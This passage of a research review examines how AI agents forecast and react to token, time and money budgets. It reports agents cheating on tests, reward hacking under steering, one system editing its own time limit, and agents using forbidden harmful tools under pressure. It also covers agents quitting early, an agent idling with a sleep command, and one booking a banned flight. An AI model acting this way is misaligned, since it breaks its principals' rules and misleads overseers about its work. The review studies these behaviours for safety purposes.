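(*C*ₖ/*k*)·*T* − *C*ₖ.

A simple way to estimate how much more an agent will need is to assume that it keeps using resources at the same average rate. A firm that has spent $100,000 in 4 of 12 steps would then expect to spend another $200,000. On Warehouse, the models usually beat this rule for storage space, where they could take planned deliveries into account, but the rule was often competitive for money. It only works if the total number of steps is known, as it is in Warehouse but not in most agent tasks.

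### What replay leaves out

All of these estimates were made outside the live run, so they could not affect what the agent did next. Lin and colleagues chose this design because estimating also uses tokens, and they wanted to keep those separate from the tokens used for the task. In a live run, an agent that expected to need 600 tokens and had 500 left might shorten its answer and finish in 450. Its forecast would then be wrong because the agent had acted on it. Another agent might make a good forecast and carry on as before. Replay cannot show which of these an agent would do.

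Replay also compares each forecast with a single continuation. If the same agent restarted from the same point, it might take a different route and use twice as many tokens. When token use varies that much, even an ideal forecaster would have to give a wide range, which the score would penalise. Some of the low hit rates may therefore reflect the unpredictability of the task. The study doesn't measure how much, because that would require several continuations from each prefix.

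### Stopping runs that will fail

A late or imprecise warning can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had stopped each recorded run at the first "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Share of failed runs' tokens saved | False alarms, per estimate on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
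| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. False alarms are more likely in long runs because each step adds another chance of one. At Sonnet's rate, a successful run with 20 estimates would have about a 50% chance of being stopped by mistake if the errors were independent. The small fall in success suggests that most successful runs were shorter than this, or that the false alarms were clustered in a few successful runs.

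The savings look surprisingly large given how late the warnings come. If 70% of failing runs still look feasible after 60% of the budget, and all runs are equally long, stopping can save at most 58% of the tokens. GPT-5.2 saved more than that. This may be partly because the stopping rule acts on the first warning, even if the model would have reversed its prediction one step later. Longer runs also contribute more to the token total. Most of the savings came from SWE-bench and Warehouse, and almost none from Search-R1.

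Two features of the calculation make the savings look larger. It leaves out the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every step. In Warehouse, the researchers also set the targets and limits after the runs so that half of the cases were impossible. A company whose agents rarely fail would save much less in total and would still have to deal with false alarms.

### Training a model to forecast

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a simpler version of Sokoban. They began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example questions paired with correct answers. This alone raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Half the test cases were possible and half impossible, so a model could score 50% by always giving the same answer. The initial 25.5% therefore probably reflects wrongly formatted answers as well as bad judgement. The researchers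 conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only the right format.

Other results from the same study cast doubt on that conclusion. Models trained on one task and tested on another reached only 41% to 50% accuracy and kept 17% to 36% of their reward. If format had been the only obstacle, the skill should have transferred better.

Forecasting how much budget a task would need was harder to teach. The untrained model's ranges contained the true value 10.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on ranges of 10% either side of the true value raised this to 26%. Fine-tuning on ranges of 1,000 tokens either side raised it above 90%, but such a range covers most of a 2,500-token budget and is of little use to a user. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 47%, and the midpoint of the range had a median error of 28%. The paper's summary presents 47% as a ceiling, but that figure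 is for Sokoban. The same kind of training reached 56.7% on Search-R1 and 78.5% for money in Warehouse, while two other small models trained on Sokoban ended at zero.

Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning failed. A correct "impossible" earned a reward of 0.2, and a range that contained the true cost earned up to 1.8, depending on how narrow it was. The researchers chose these rewards to discourage the model from always answering "impossible". The model did so anyway, or produced answers in an invalid format, presumably because it almost never guessed a correct range by chance and so had no success to learn from.

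### Changing strategy when the budget changes

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents adapt to the number of tool calls they are allowed. Their main test was BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches per question with a budget of 30 searches and 14.24 with a budget of 100. Its accuracy rose only from 10.5% to 12.6%.

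The result shows that this agent stopped when it thought it had an answer or was stuck, whatever the limit was. It isn't evidence that the agent ignored its budget, because the agent had no display of it. The agent reached the limit of 30 on only 9% of questions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash reached it on 43%, and it did search more when the limit rose, going from 22.77 to 29.93 searches.

The team then added a budget tracker. After every tool result, it shows how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. The opening prompt also tells the agent what to do at each level:

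| Budget left | Advice to the agent |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | Explore broadly, with 3–5 different searches at once and up to 2–3 pages |
| 30–70% | Make 2–3 precise searches and read 1–2 pages that fill gaps |
| 10–30% | Make one focused search and read at most one page |
| Under 10% | Avoid the tool that has run out; answer "None" if still uncertain and unable to search |

With a budget of 100, the tracker raised accuracy on BrowseComp by one to two points for each of three models. The table shows larger effects elsewhere. τ²-bench tests customer-service conversations, and SWE-bench Verified is a checked set of 500 software issues.

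| Test and model | Budget (calls) | Success without tracker | With tracker | Calls used without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 | 45.7 |
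| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 | 55.1 |

The largest gain, 18.6 points, came where agents were using 46 of their 50 calls on average. Many of those runs must have been close to the limit, and an agent that sees the limit coming can submit a repair before the software ends the run. This is probably the main way the tracker helped on SWE-bench. It can't explain the gain on τ²-bench with a 50-call budget, where agents used fewer than seven calls. The tracker's advice, or its repeated reminder to make the best use of the available resources, may have helped there. The experiments compare the whole tracker with no tracker, so they can't separate the effect of the meter from that of the instructions. A meter alone may do little, as Ramp, a financial software company, found that an agent ignored one.

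Liu and colleagues extended the tracker into a fuller method called BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling). The agent first sorts the clues in a question into those that can produce candidate answers and those that can only confirm one. For a question about an unnamed scientist, a birthplace and profession might produce a list of names, while the title of an obscure lecture is more useful for checking them. The agent keeps its plan as a branching checklist that records each step's outcome and how much of the budget it used. Failed steps stay on the checklist so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

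When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt checks it against every clue. If the answer fits them all, it counts as verified. If some clues remain unchecked and enough budget is left, the agent continues. If the answer contradicts a clue, or completing the current approach would use too much budget, the agent starts again on a different approach with a summary of what it has learned. This repeats until a budget runs out, and another model then picks the best verified answer.

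With 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. Much of the gain came from using budget that the simpler agent had left unused, since BATS made 87 searches per question instead of 14 and cost about $1.10 instead of 10 cents. When BATS stopped at its first verified answer, it scored 18.7%. The better comparison is with repeated independent attempts that use the same total number of calls, with the final answer chosen by vote. BATS was more accurate than this method at every budget tested. On a Chinese version of the test, BATS exceeded 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question, while voting needed more than 50 cents to reach that level.

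### Agents that overrun, and agents that stop early

Agents can run out of budget even when they can check how much is left. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items to label, such as product listings. Asking a large model about every item would have far exceeded the budget of 5 million tokens and 10 hours, so the agents had to build a method that used less, such as a small trained model. They had one tool for checking the remaining tokens and another for the remaining time. They were told to check both regularly and warned that the run would end when either ran out.

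Of 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, and eight of these had produced no output file. Sonthalia and colleagues don't report how often the agents checked the meters, so it isn't clear how many failures came from not checking. In one run, a summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mentions keeping an eye on the budget, but the agent then started a script that called a model thousands of times, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. Checking a meter between steps doesn't prevent a single step from using all the remaining budget. Before starting the script, the agent needed to multiply how much of the budget one call would use by the number of calls.

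The researchers repeated the 21 runs with the budget still stated but no longer enforced. Some results improved a great deal. For example, Opus 5's average on a task of detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most results did not recover fully, and 47 of the 60 runs (48 before) still fell short of what the same model achieved when it labelled items one at a time.

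The other 39 runs ended because the agent declared the task complete, sometimes far too soon. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file with millions of entries, and the tool displayed the first 49 with a note on how to see more. The agent labelled 49 items and stopped with about 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left. A larger budget, or a better meter, would have made no difference to that run. (An agent may also stop because it wrongly thinks its context is nearly full, which some developers call context anxiety and which the next section discusses.)

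Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested early stopping directly by asking agents to work for a full stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted 222 tasks at three requested durations, and could check a clock. Nothing forced it to stop at the requested time. For the same task, running time grew roughly as

running time ∝ (requested time)^*s*,

where *s* would be 1 for an agent that followed the request exactly and 0 for one that ignored it.

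| Agent | *s* | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | Runs within 5% of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.24 | 1.9 times | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 5.0 times | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.90 | 12.1 times | 63% |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. On the longest request for each task, it stopped early in 89% of cases, typically after about 30% of the requested time. On the shortest, it overran in 79% of cases, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. It responded more to the request on open-ended work, such as improving the score of an optimisation program, where *s* was 0.77. But on one such task, it worked for only 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150. The difference between Fable and Astra comes mainly from the models, since it remained when the researchers ran Fable in OpenAI's software and Astra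 in Anthropic's.

It is sensible for an agent to stop early if it has finished the work, and filling the remaining time can be pointless. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed and could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. An operator who looked only at running times would think the agent had worked the whole time.

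## What do agents do when they believe the budget is running out?

Agents that believe their budget is nearly gone often wrap up. They summarise, narrow the work and stop, sometimes long before they need to. Some cheat, and in one well-known case an agent edited the limit itself. Developers have described early wrap-up in some detail, though mostly without publishing rates. The evidence that shortage causes cheating is thinner, because agents also cheat when nobody has mentioned a shortage. (Whether a deadline makes agents break safety rules is the subject of the next section.)

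In this section, we say an agent "believes" that 10,000 tokens remain if it states that figure in its reasoning or plans its work as though the figure were true.

### Finishing in an orderly way

An agent near a real limit should save its work, drop whatever matters least and write down what remains undone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did some of this unprompted, according to *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. As the model approached the end of its context window, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more decisively. Early in the window it ran several commands or read several files at once, but it became more cautious with tools near the end, which is sensible because the output of every call takes up room.

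An orderly finish also has drawbacks. The model wrote more summary text when the context window was shorter, and Cognition sometimes saw it use more tokens on summaries than on the problem. Some summaries paraphrased the task and left out important details, and performance fell when Cognition relied on the model's notes instead of its own compaction software. In the leap-year example, if the agent wrote only "fix the date function" and didn't list the failing tests, it would have to find them again later.

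### Context anxiety

Cognition found that the same model also finished too early. It cut corners or left work unfinished when it judged that its context window was nearly full, even though plenty of room remained. The company called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and stated these wrong estimates as very precise figures. An instruction at the start of the prompt was not enough to stop this, so Cognition had to put reminders at both the start and the end.

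Cognition got better results with a test version of the model that Anthropic offered, which had a window of 1 million tokens. Cognition let the agent use only 200,000 of them, and the model then behaved normally.

This suggests that the budget the model believed it had, rather than its actual budget, drove the behaviour. Suppose the agent has used 180,000 tokens. It can use only 20,000 more with either a 200,000-token window or the larger window under Cognition's cap, but the larger window itself has room for another 820,000. The shortcuts appeared only with the smaller window.

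The comparison also weakens the explanation that agents do worse work late in their window because the history is long, rather than because they believe a limit is near. Models do use a long history less accurately than a short one, but the history could grow to the same length in both of Cognition's set-ups, so length alone should have harmed both.

This is a developer's observation, not a controlled experiment. Cognition published no rates, number of runs or side-by-side results. The version with the larger window may have differed in other ways, and Cognition did not report what the model estimated with that window. It is also unclear why the estimates were wrong. Anthropic gives Sonnet 4.5 a running count of its remaining context window, but Cognition does not mention whether that count reached the model inside Devin.

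Anthropic reports that, in its software for building applications over several hours, Sonnet 4.5 kept wrapping up early even after compaction, which shortens the agent's history so that work can continue past a full context window. The company's engineers resorted to context resets, which clear the window and start a new agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. Resets make the software more complicated and add tokens and delay to every run. They also give the agent a short history, so their success cannot show whether Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early because it believed its budget was running out or because its history was long. Cognition's workaround is better evidence on that point.

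### What later models do

The tendency to wrap up early seems to have faded in at least one line of models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", and ran it in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, reporting that the behaviour was gone with Opus 4.5 and that the resets had become "dead weight". Neither account gives rates, so the two may differ only in wording.

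*Lost in Context* (2026) later applied the name "context anxiety" to a different behaviour, in which models declare a problem unsolvable within their token budget when they could in theory have solved it. The paper hypothesises that these models overestimate how many tokens the problem will need. Models that showed context anxiety overestimated their token needs by about 24%, while those that attempted the problem without expressing it underestimated by 19%.

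An error of that size can decide whether an agent starts. If a problem takes 10,000 tokens, the overestimate would be 12,400 and the underestimate 8,100. With 11,000 tokens left, which is enough, an agent with the high estimate would give up and one with the low estimate would go ahead. The low estimates are consistent with the results of Lin and colleagues. In every environment they tested, models underestimated their remaining needs more often than they overestimated them.

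The difference does not prove that high estimates cause agents to give up. The comparison groups models by what they did, and whatever makes a model pessimistic about a problem could both raise its estimate and make it quit. A stronger test would give the same model different estimates for the same problem. Context anxiety also does not always save tokens. Incorrect solutions from models with context anxiety used more tokens than other incorrect solutions.

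*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) uses the term for agents that compact their history too early. In its experiment, models decided when to compact, with or without an instruction to consider it only after using 85% of their context budget. The table shows the median point at which they first compacted.

| Model | Context budget | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
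| Kimi | 128,000 tokens | about 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek | 256,000 tokens | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus | 128,000 tokens | almost never compacted | 16% |

Without the instruction, Opus typically made its first summary with about 20,000 tokens in use and more than 100,000 free. Summarising this early is a milder fault than abandoning a task, because the agent carries on afterwards, and it may not always be a fault, because a shorter history takes less compute to reread. With a context budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi K3 processed 41% fewer tokens in total when it managed its own context than under the alternative, though its maximum context size was the same in both cases.

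An agent can also compact its context early without believing that it is short of space. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* notes that developers train many models to keep their context short, which could produce the same habit. Stopping early isn't clear evidence of a belief that the budget is running out, either. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's experiments, Claude Fable 5.1 stopped well before the requested time, although it had access to a clock and nothing forced it to finish.

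### The "desperate" vector

Behaviour alone can't show what happens inside a model as its budget runs down. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in which Cognition had noticed context anxiety.

When a model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, the activations. An activation vector is a direction in the space of those numbers, and some directions correspond to concepts. To find directions for emotions, the team had the model write stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. The researchers then averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions:

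*v*ₑ = *h̄*ₑ − *h̄*,

where *h̄*ₑ is the average activation for emotion *e* and *h̄* the average over all of them. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, to make the vectors less sensitive to unrelated features.

A vector of this kind has two uses. Researchers can measure how strongly the model's current activations point along it. The "desperate" vector, for instance, raises the probability of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". They can also add the vector to the activations while the model is running, which is known as steering:

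*h*′ = *h* + *s*·*n*·*v̂*ₑ.

Here *h* is the original activation, *v̂*ₑ is the vector scaled to length 1, *n* is the average size of activations at that layer, and *s* is the chosen strength. A negative *s* pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Steering tests whether the vector influences a behaviour, whereas measurement can show only that the vector is active when the behaviour occurs.

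In one steering test, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The ratings ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. The researchers steered the model with emotion vectors at strength 0.5 while it processed half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences beforehand.

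The evidence about token budgets is only observational. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* describes a case in which the "desperate" vector became active as Claude recognised that it had used a considerable part of its computational budget. The model then wrote, "I need to be efficient. Let me continue with the remaining tasks." The article says that the vector prompted this reasoning, but their occurring together doesn't establish that, since both could result from the model having read how much of its budget was gone. Even with the vector active, the agent carried on with its work in an orderly way.

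The causal evidence comes from coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. These tasks tested for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In an example in The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an unrealistically short time. The "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed. Eventually the model wrote a function that passed the tests by using a mathematical property all the test lists shared, but that would not work for lists in general.

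Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of reward hacking, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Under "desperate" steering, the model sometimes cheated while reasoning methodically and showing no sign of emotion, so someone reading the output could have missed the steering's influence. When the team reduced "calm", the model was visibly emotional, writing in capitals and celebrating when the tests passed.

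The impossible time limit in these tasks applied to the running time of the function the agent was writing. Even if the agent had been given a whole day and millions of tokens, the function would still have been too slow. The tasks therefore show how agents respond to repeated failure on an impossible task, rather than to a shortage of time.

Showing that a shrinking budget makes agents cheat by way of this vector requires evidence that the shrinking budget activates the vector and that the vector causes cheating. The steering results support the second link, at least on impossible coding tasks, but the evidence for the first is observational. An experimenter could test the first link by changing only the number of tokens the agent reads it has left, then measuring both the vector and the rate of cheating. There is some reason to expect the vector to respond, because changing a number in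 the prompt affected the "afraid" vector, which rose as the dose of the painkiller Tylenol mentioned by a user increased from 500 to 16,000 milligrams. But steering may push activations further than any real shortage would, so the size of its effect is a poor guide to what happens in ordinary use.

Researchers also disagree about what the vectors represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story method with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. Averages of these vectors matched stories to the correct emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. A "desperate" reading may therefore partly reflect words associated with urgency, which an agent is likely to use when writing about running out of tokens. This objection applies less to the steering results than to the token-budget observation,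 because steering changes what the model does.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to the term "functional emotions" on the grounds that Claude's representations do not narrow attention or speed up decisions as human emotions do. If so, the word "desperate" is a poor basis for predicting that an agent will rush. "Context anxiety" is likewise only a name for a pattern of behaviour, since Cognition did not measure anything inside the model. Nobody has shown that the "desperate" vector causes agents to wrap up early.

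### Changing the limit

An agent that reaches a limit can sometimes extend it. The standard example is a system that Sakana AI and academic collaborators built in 2024 to generate machine learning research ideas, run the experiments and write up the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when the system's experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and gives an example in which the system changed the limit from two hours to four.

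The system had permission to modify its experiment code, including the scripts that set the time limit. Changing "2" to "4" is much easier than speeding up a slow experiment, and the system may have treated the timeout as another error to fix. A human programmer might do the same without thinking of it as cheating. Whether the change breaks a rule depends on whether anyone has said that the limit is fixed. If an agent can edit a limit, that limit is advisory in practice, even if the developer thinks of it as a hard one.

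The same system also misused resources when no limit was involved. In one run its code kept relaunching itself until someone intervened, and in another it saved copies of its progress that filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Careless coding explains these runs even if the system had no belief about a budget, and it may also explain some of the cases where the system edited its time limit. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the system, says that the system "sometimes" tried to extend the limit, but gives no rate.

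Agents also tamper with timing when they are scored on speed, as METR reported in 2025. In METR's most heavily exploited task, agents had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model while keeping the resulting weights essentially the same. According to BlueDot, which published an attempt to reproduce METR's results, the score was the logarithm of the running time in seconds, and lower was better. An agent could also get the right weights by copying them instead of training.

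Suppose the original program takes 300 seconds. Under the formula, an agent that honestly halves the time improves its score by log 2, while one that copies the weights in three seconds improves it by log 100, which is worth more than six successive halvings. METR reported cheating in almost every run of this task. However, the agents were trying to minimise the program's running time, not running out of time themselves, so an agent with hours to spare would have had just as much to gain from copying the weights.

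The AI Scientist is therefore the closer match to an agent that reaches a limit and changes it. The agents in the last section that probed when their runs would end were looking for a limit rather than changing one.

### Cheating when nobody mentions a shortage

Agents often cheat even when nobody has told them that time or tokens are short, which suggests that shortage isn't the main cause. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, tested nine agents in ten categories of task in *CheatBench*. In most tasks, the agent is expected to work honestly but can find a clue that leads to a way of cheating. In one, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent counts as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it just notices the clue.

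One category, "menial computation", does involve a time limit. The agent sits a timed interview with tasks such as finding the two prime factors of a number without using code. The table separates this category from the others, and the last column is an average calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Overall | Timed interview | Average of the other nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 10% | 11% |
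| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 80% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 43% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 100% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 100% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 100% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 100% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 100% | 75% |

(One of the nine other categories, sycophancy, measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views, so its figure is not a rate of cheating in the ordinary sense.)

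Excluding the timed interview, the averages still range from 11% to 75%. Seven of the nine agents cheated more in the interview than elsewhere, but the time limit may not be the reason. The task bans code, the obvious tool for factoring a number, and using it counts as cheating. An agent might break that ban just as often with unlimited time.

Difficulty seems to matter in the other categories. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of runs in mathematical research, where it had to prove an open conjecture, but in no more than 20% of runs in any other category. In a protein-design task, the checking software rejected seven designs by the older Claude Opus 5. The agent found a colleague's submitted designs and wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at them, but its next command opened the file. The cheating followed repeated failure, as it did in the impossible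 coding tasks, and no budget was close to running out.

Agents can try to cheat even when a task is solvable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and a defined path to the solution, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Shortage is therefore at most one cause of cheating. It could still make cheating more common, since CheatBench didn't run the same tasks with large and small budgets. Such a comparison would need care, because seemingly minor changes to a test can have large effects. When Phan and colleagues asked agents to show chess ability against other players instead of beating the best chess algorithms, cheating fell sharply. When they ran Muse Spark 1.3 in general-purpose agent software instead of its developer's own,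 its average cheating rate, excluding sycophancy, rose from 42% to 97%.

Reminders to work honestly also had mixed effects. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. In the tests, reminders often reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to solve the problem itself. A budget warning also adds an instruction to the prompt, so an experimenter would have to check whether agents respond to the shortage or to the wording.

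## Does a deadline make agents break safety rules?

Agents break rules more often after they read messages about a deadline, but messages about money or lax supervision have about the same effect. The clearest trigger in the evidence is a goal that can't be reached within the rules. A deadline can make a goal impossible in this way by leaving too little time to reach it by permitted means. The main studies don't test this directly, because they state the deadline or target in the prompt without changing the agent's real budget.

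### A permitted tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 5,874 tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an agent copying itself or extending its own reach). Each task offers two simulated tools that would achieve the same result. The system prompt forbids one of them and describes the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the server is at fault, so it has no reason to keep adjusting its call. The forbidden tool works, and the run ends when the agent calls it. In one task, the agent has to complete a security audit, and the forbidden tool clears the audit's flags.

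An agent that keeps refusing to break the rules receives up to twelve increasingly intense messages. The senders also rise in rank, from an automated system to an executive or board member. The agent has up to twelve turns after each message. If it declares that it is giving up, it just receives the next message. To behave correctly, the agent has to refuse repeatedly, and it cannot finish the task without breaking the rules.

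The benchmark has 979 scenarios and runs each with six kinds of pressure, meaning circumstances that make it costly or impossible to do the task within the rules. Messages about time combine five elements:

| Element | Mildest message | Strongest message |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness of the deadline | More than six months | Less than an hour |
| Loss of operations from delay | Under 5% | Over 95% |
| Urgency, relative to a normal request | 1 times | 50 times |
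| Interval between progress checks | One month | One second |
| Resources available | 105% of normal | Over 2,000% of normal |

Because of the last element, an agent that reads the strongest messages has almost no time but nearly unlimited resources. The paper puts anything like a shrinking budget under a separate heading, "resource deprivation", which covers falling processing power and tool calls that become more expensive until only one is left. One of its two definitions of that heading also includes a cut in the time allotted to the task. The results for "time" therefore apply to an approaching deadline with high stakes, which is only part of what a budget in minutes would involve.

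### Time compared with other kinds of pressure

On average, agents had used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks before any pressure message arrived, and in 46.9% by the end. The table covers seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Before any message | By the end, all kinds of pressure | By the end, time pressure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
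| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

Under time pressure, agents used the forbidden tool in 46.4% of tasks, the fourth-highest rate among the six kinds of pressure. The rate was 49.0% under financial pressure, 48.2% each under lax oversight and resource deprivation, 45.3% under threats to the agent itself and 42.8% under offers of power. These rates span 6.2 percentage points, whereas giving the tool a harmless-sounding name, with the warnings unchanged, raised the average by 17.3 points. The tool's name therefore mattered much more than the kind of pressure.

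Time pressure had the largest effect of the six kinds of pressure on only two models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by less than a point in both. In o3-mini, its effect was 12.7 points smaller than that of resource deprivation. But the two models that used the forbidden tool least, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, both responded most to shortages of time and resources. Claude Sonnet 4 used the tool in 15.9% of tasks under time pressure and 17.3% under resource deprivation, compared with 7.2% to 11.8% under the other four kinds. The pattern was weaker in o3. Shortages may have more effect on models that resist other kinds of pressure, although a comparison of twelve models on six measures will produce some patterns by chance.

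The categories also overlap. In a published run of the audit task, the messages gave Gemini 2.0 Flash both a deadline and the chance that an unauthorised action would be detected, which fell from 60% to about 9%. The agent mentioned the 96 hours remaining and the low risk of detection before it cleared the flags. We can't tell from this run whether it would have cleared them with only the deadline.

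### How much of the rise comes from being asked again

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% overstates the effect of pressure. An agent counts as having failed if it uses the forbidden tool at any point, so its score can never go down. The first figure covers at most 12 turns and the second up to 156. Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of failing at each stage, whatever the messages say. After the first stage and twelve more, the share of tasks failed would be

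1 − (1 − *p*)¹³.

GPT-4o failed 4.7% of tasks at the first stage. From that rate, the formula predicts that it would fail 46.5% by the end, and the actual figure is 46.1%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the formula predicts only 39%, but the actual figure is 78%. Either the messages or the growing number of errors from the permitted tool must have made that model more likely to fail after the first stage. For o3, the formula predicts 25%, but the actual figure is only 10.5%, probably because an agent that resists once on a given task tends to resist again. GPT-4o's close match may therefore be partly a coincidence, but it shows that repetition alone could produce a rise of this size.

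The timing of the failures suggests that the messages had an effect. Of GPT-4o's failures, 22.3% came after the first message, compared with 3.8% after each of the next two, and more than 90% of its forbidden calls came immediately after a message. This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-4o gave up at about half of the stages, and an agent that gives up is sent another message next.

Failures did not become more common as the deadline got closer. Averaged over models and kinds of pressure, 34.9% of failures came before any pressure message, 23.3% after the first and mildest, and 1.4% after the last. Most agents that were going to fail had done so before the last message, so it is hard to tell whether a one-hour deadline is more dangerous than a six-month one. The 18.6% baseline comes from runs with no messages, although Sehwag and colleagues included neutral messages in their scenario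 files. A better control would send the agent as many neutral messages as pressure messages.

### Rules that leave no way to succeed

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that pressure can arise from the work itself, without anyone applying it. They distinguish three sources:

- Resource scarcity, when the time, steps or money left won't cover the required checks.
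- Environmental friction, when tools keep failing, information is missing, or a rigid rule blocks timely action.
- Social inducement, when a user stresses the urgency, pleads, or points out a forbidden shortcut.

A preliminary study looked for this effect in TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips within constraints such as a budget and the type of food. The researchers extended runs from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, with no feedback on mistakes. In another version, they made the tools occasionally return errors and incomplete results. Agents met fewer constraints in both versions, and the drop was larger for the user's explicit requirements than for common-sense ones. This isn't evidence about short budgets, since the agents had more steps than usual. They may have lost track of the constraints as the history grew.

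The main experiment used TravelPlanner, two other agent benchmarks and a medical scenario, with goals that conflicted with the rules. In one example, a user had to be in Tokyo by 9:00, but the agent was not allowed to book flights. It searched for trains and found that the fastest would arrive five hours late. After several more attempts, it reasoned that the strict policy would lead to failure and booked a flight "as an exception". Given the same task without the urgent wording, the agent apologised and explained that no permitted route was available. Refusal was correct here and in some of the other tasks.

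Jiang and Tang measured adherence to the rules at every step. If *T* is the number of steps, *K*ₜ the number of rules that apply at step *t*, and *c*ₜₖ is 1 when the agent satisfies rule *k* and 0 otherwise, a run's adherence is

*A* = (1/*T*) · Σₜ (1/*K*ₜ) · Σₖ *c*ₜₖ.

The table gives 1 − *A*, the average share of checks that agents without added safeguards failed, not the share of runs that contained a violation. An agent that follows four rules for nine steps and breaks one of them at the tenth would fail only 2.5% of its checks.

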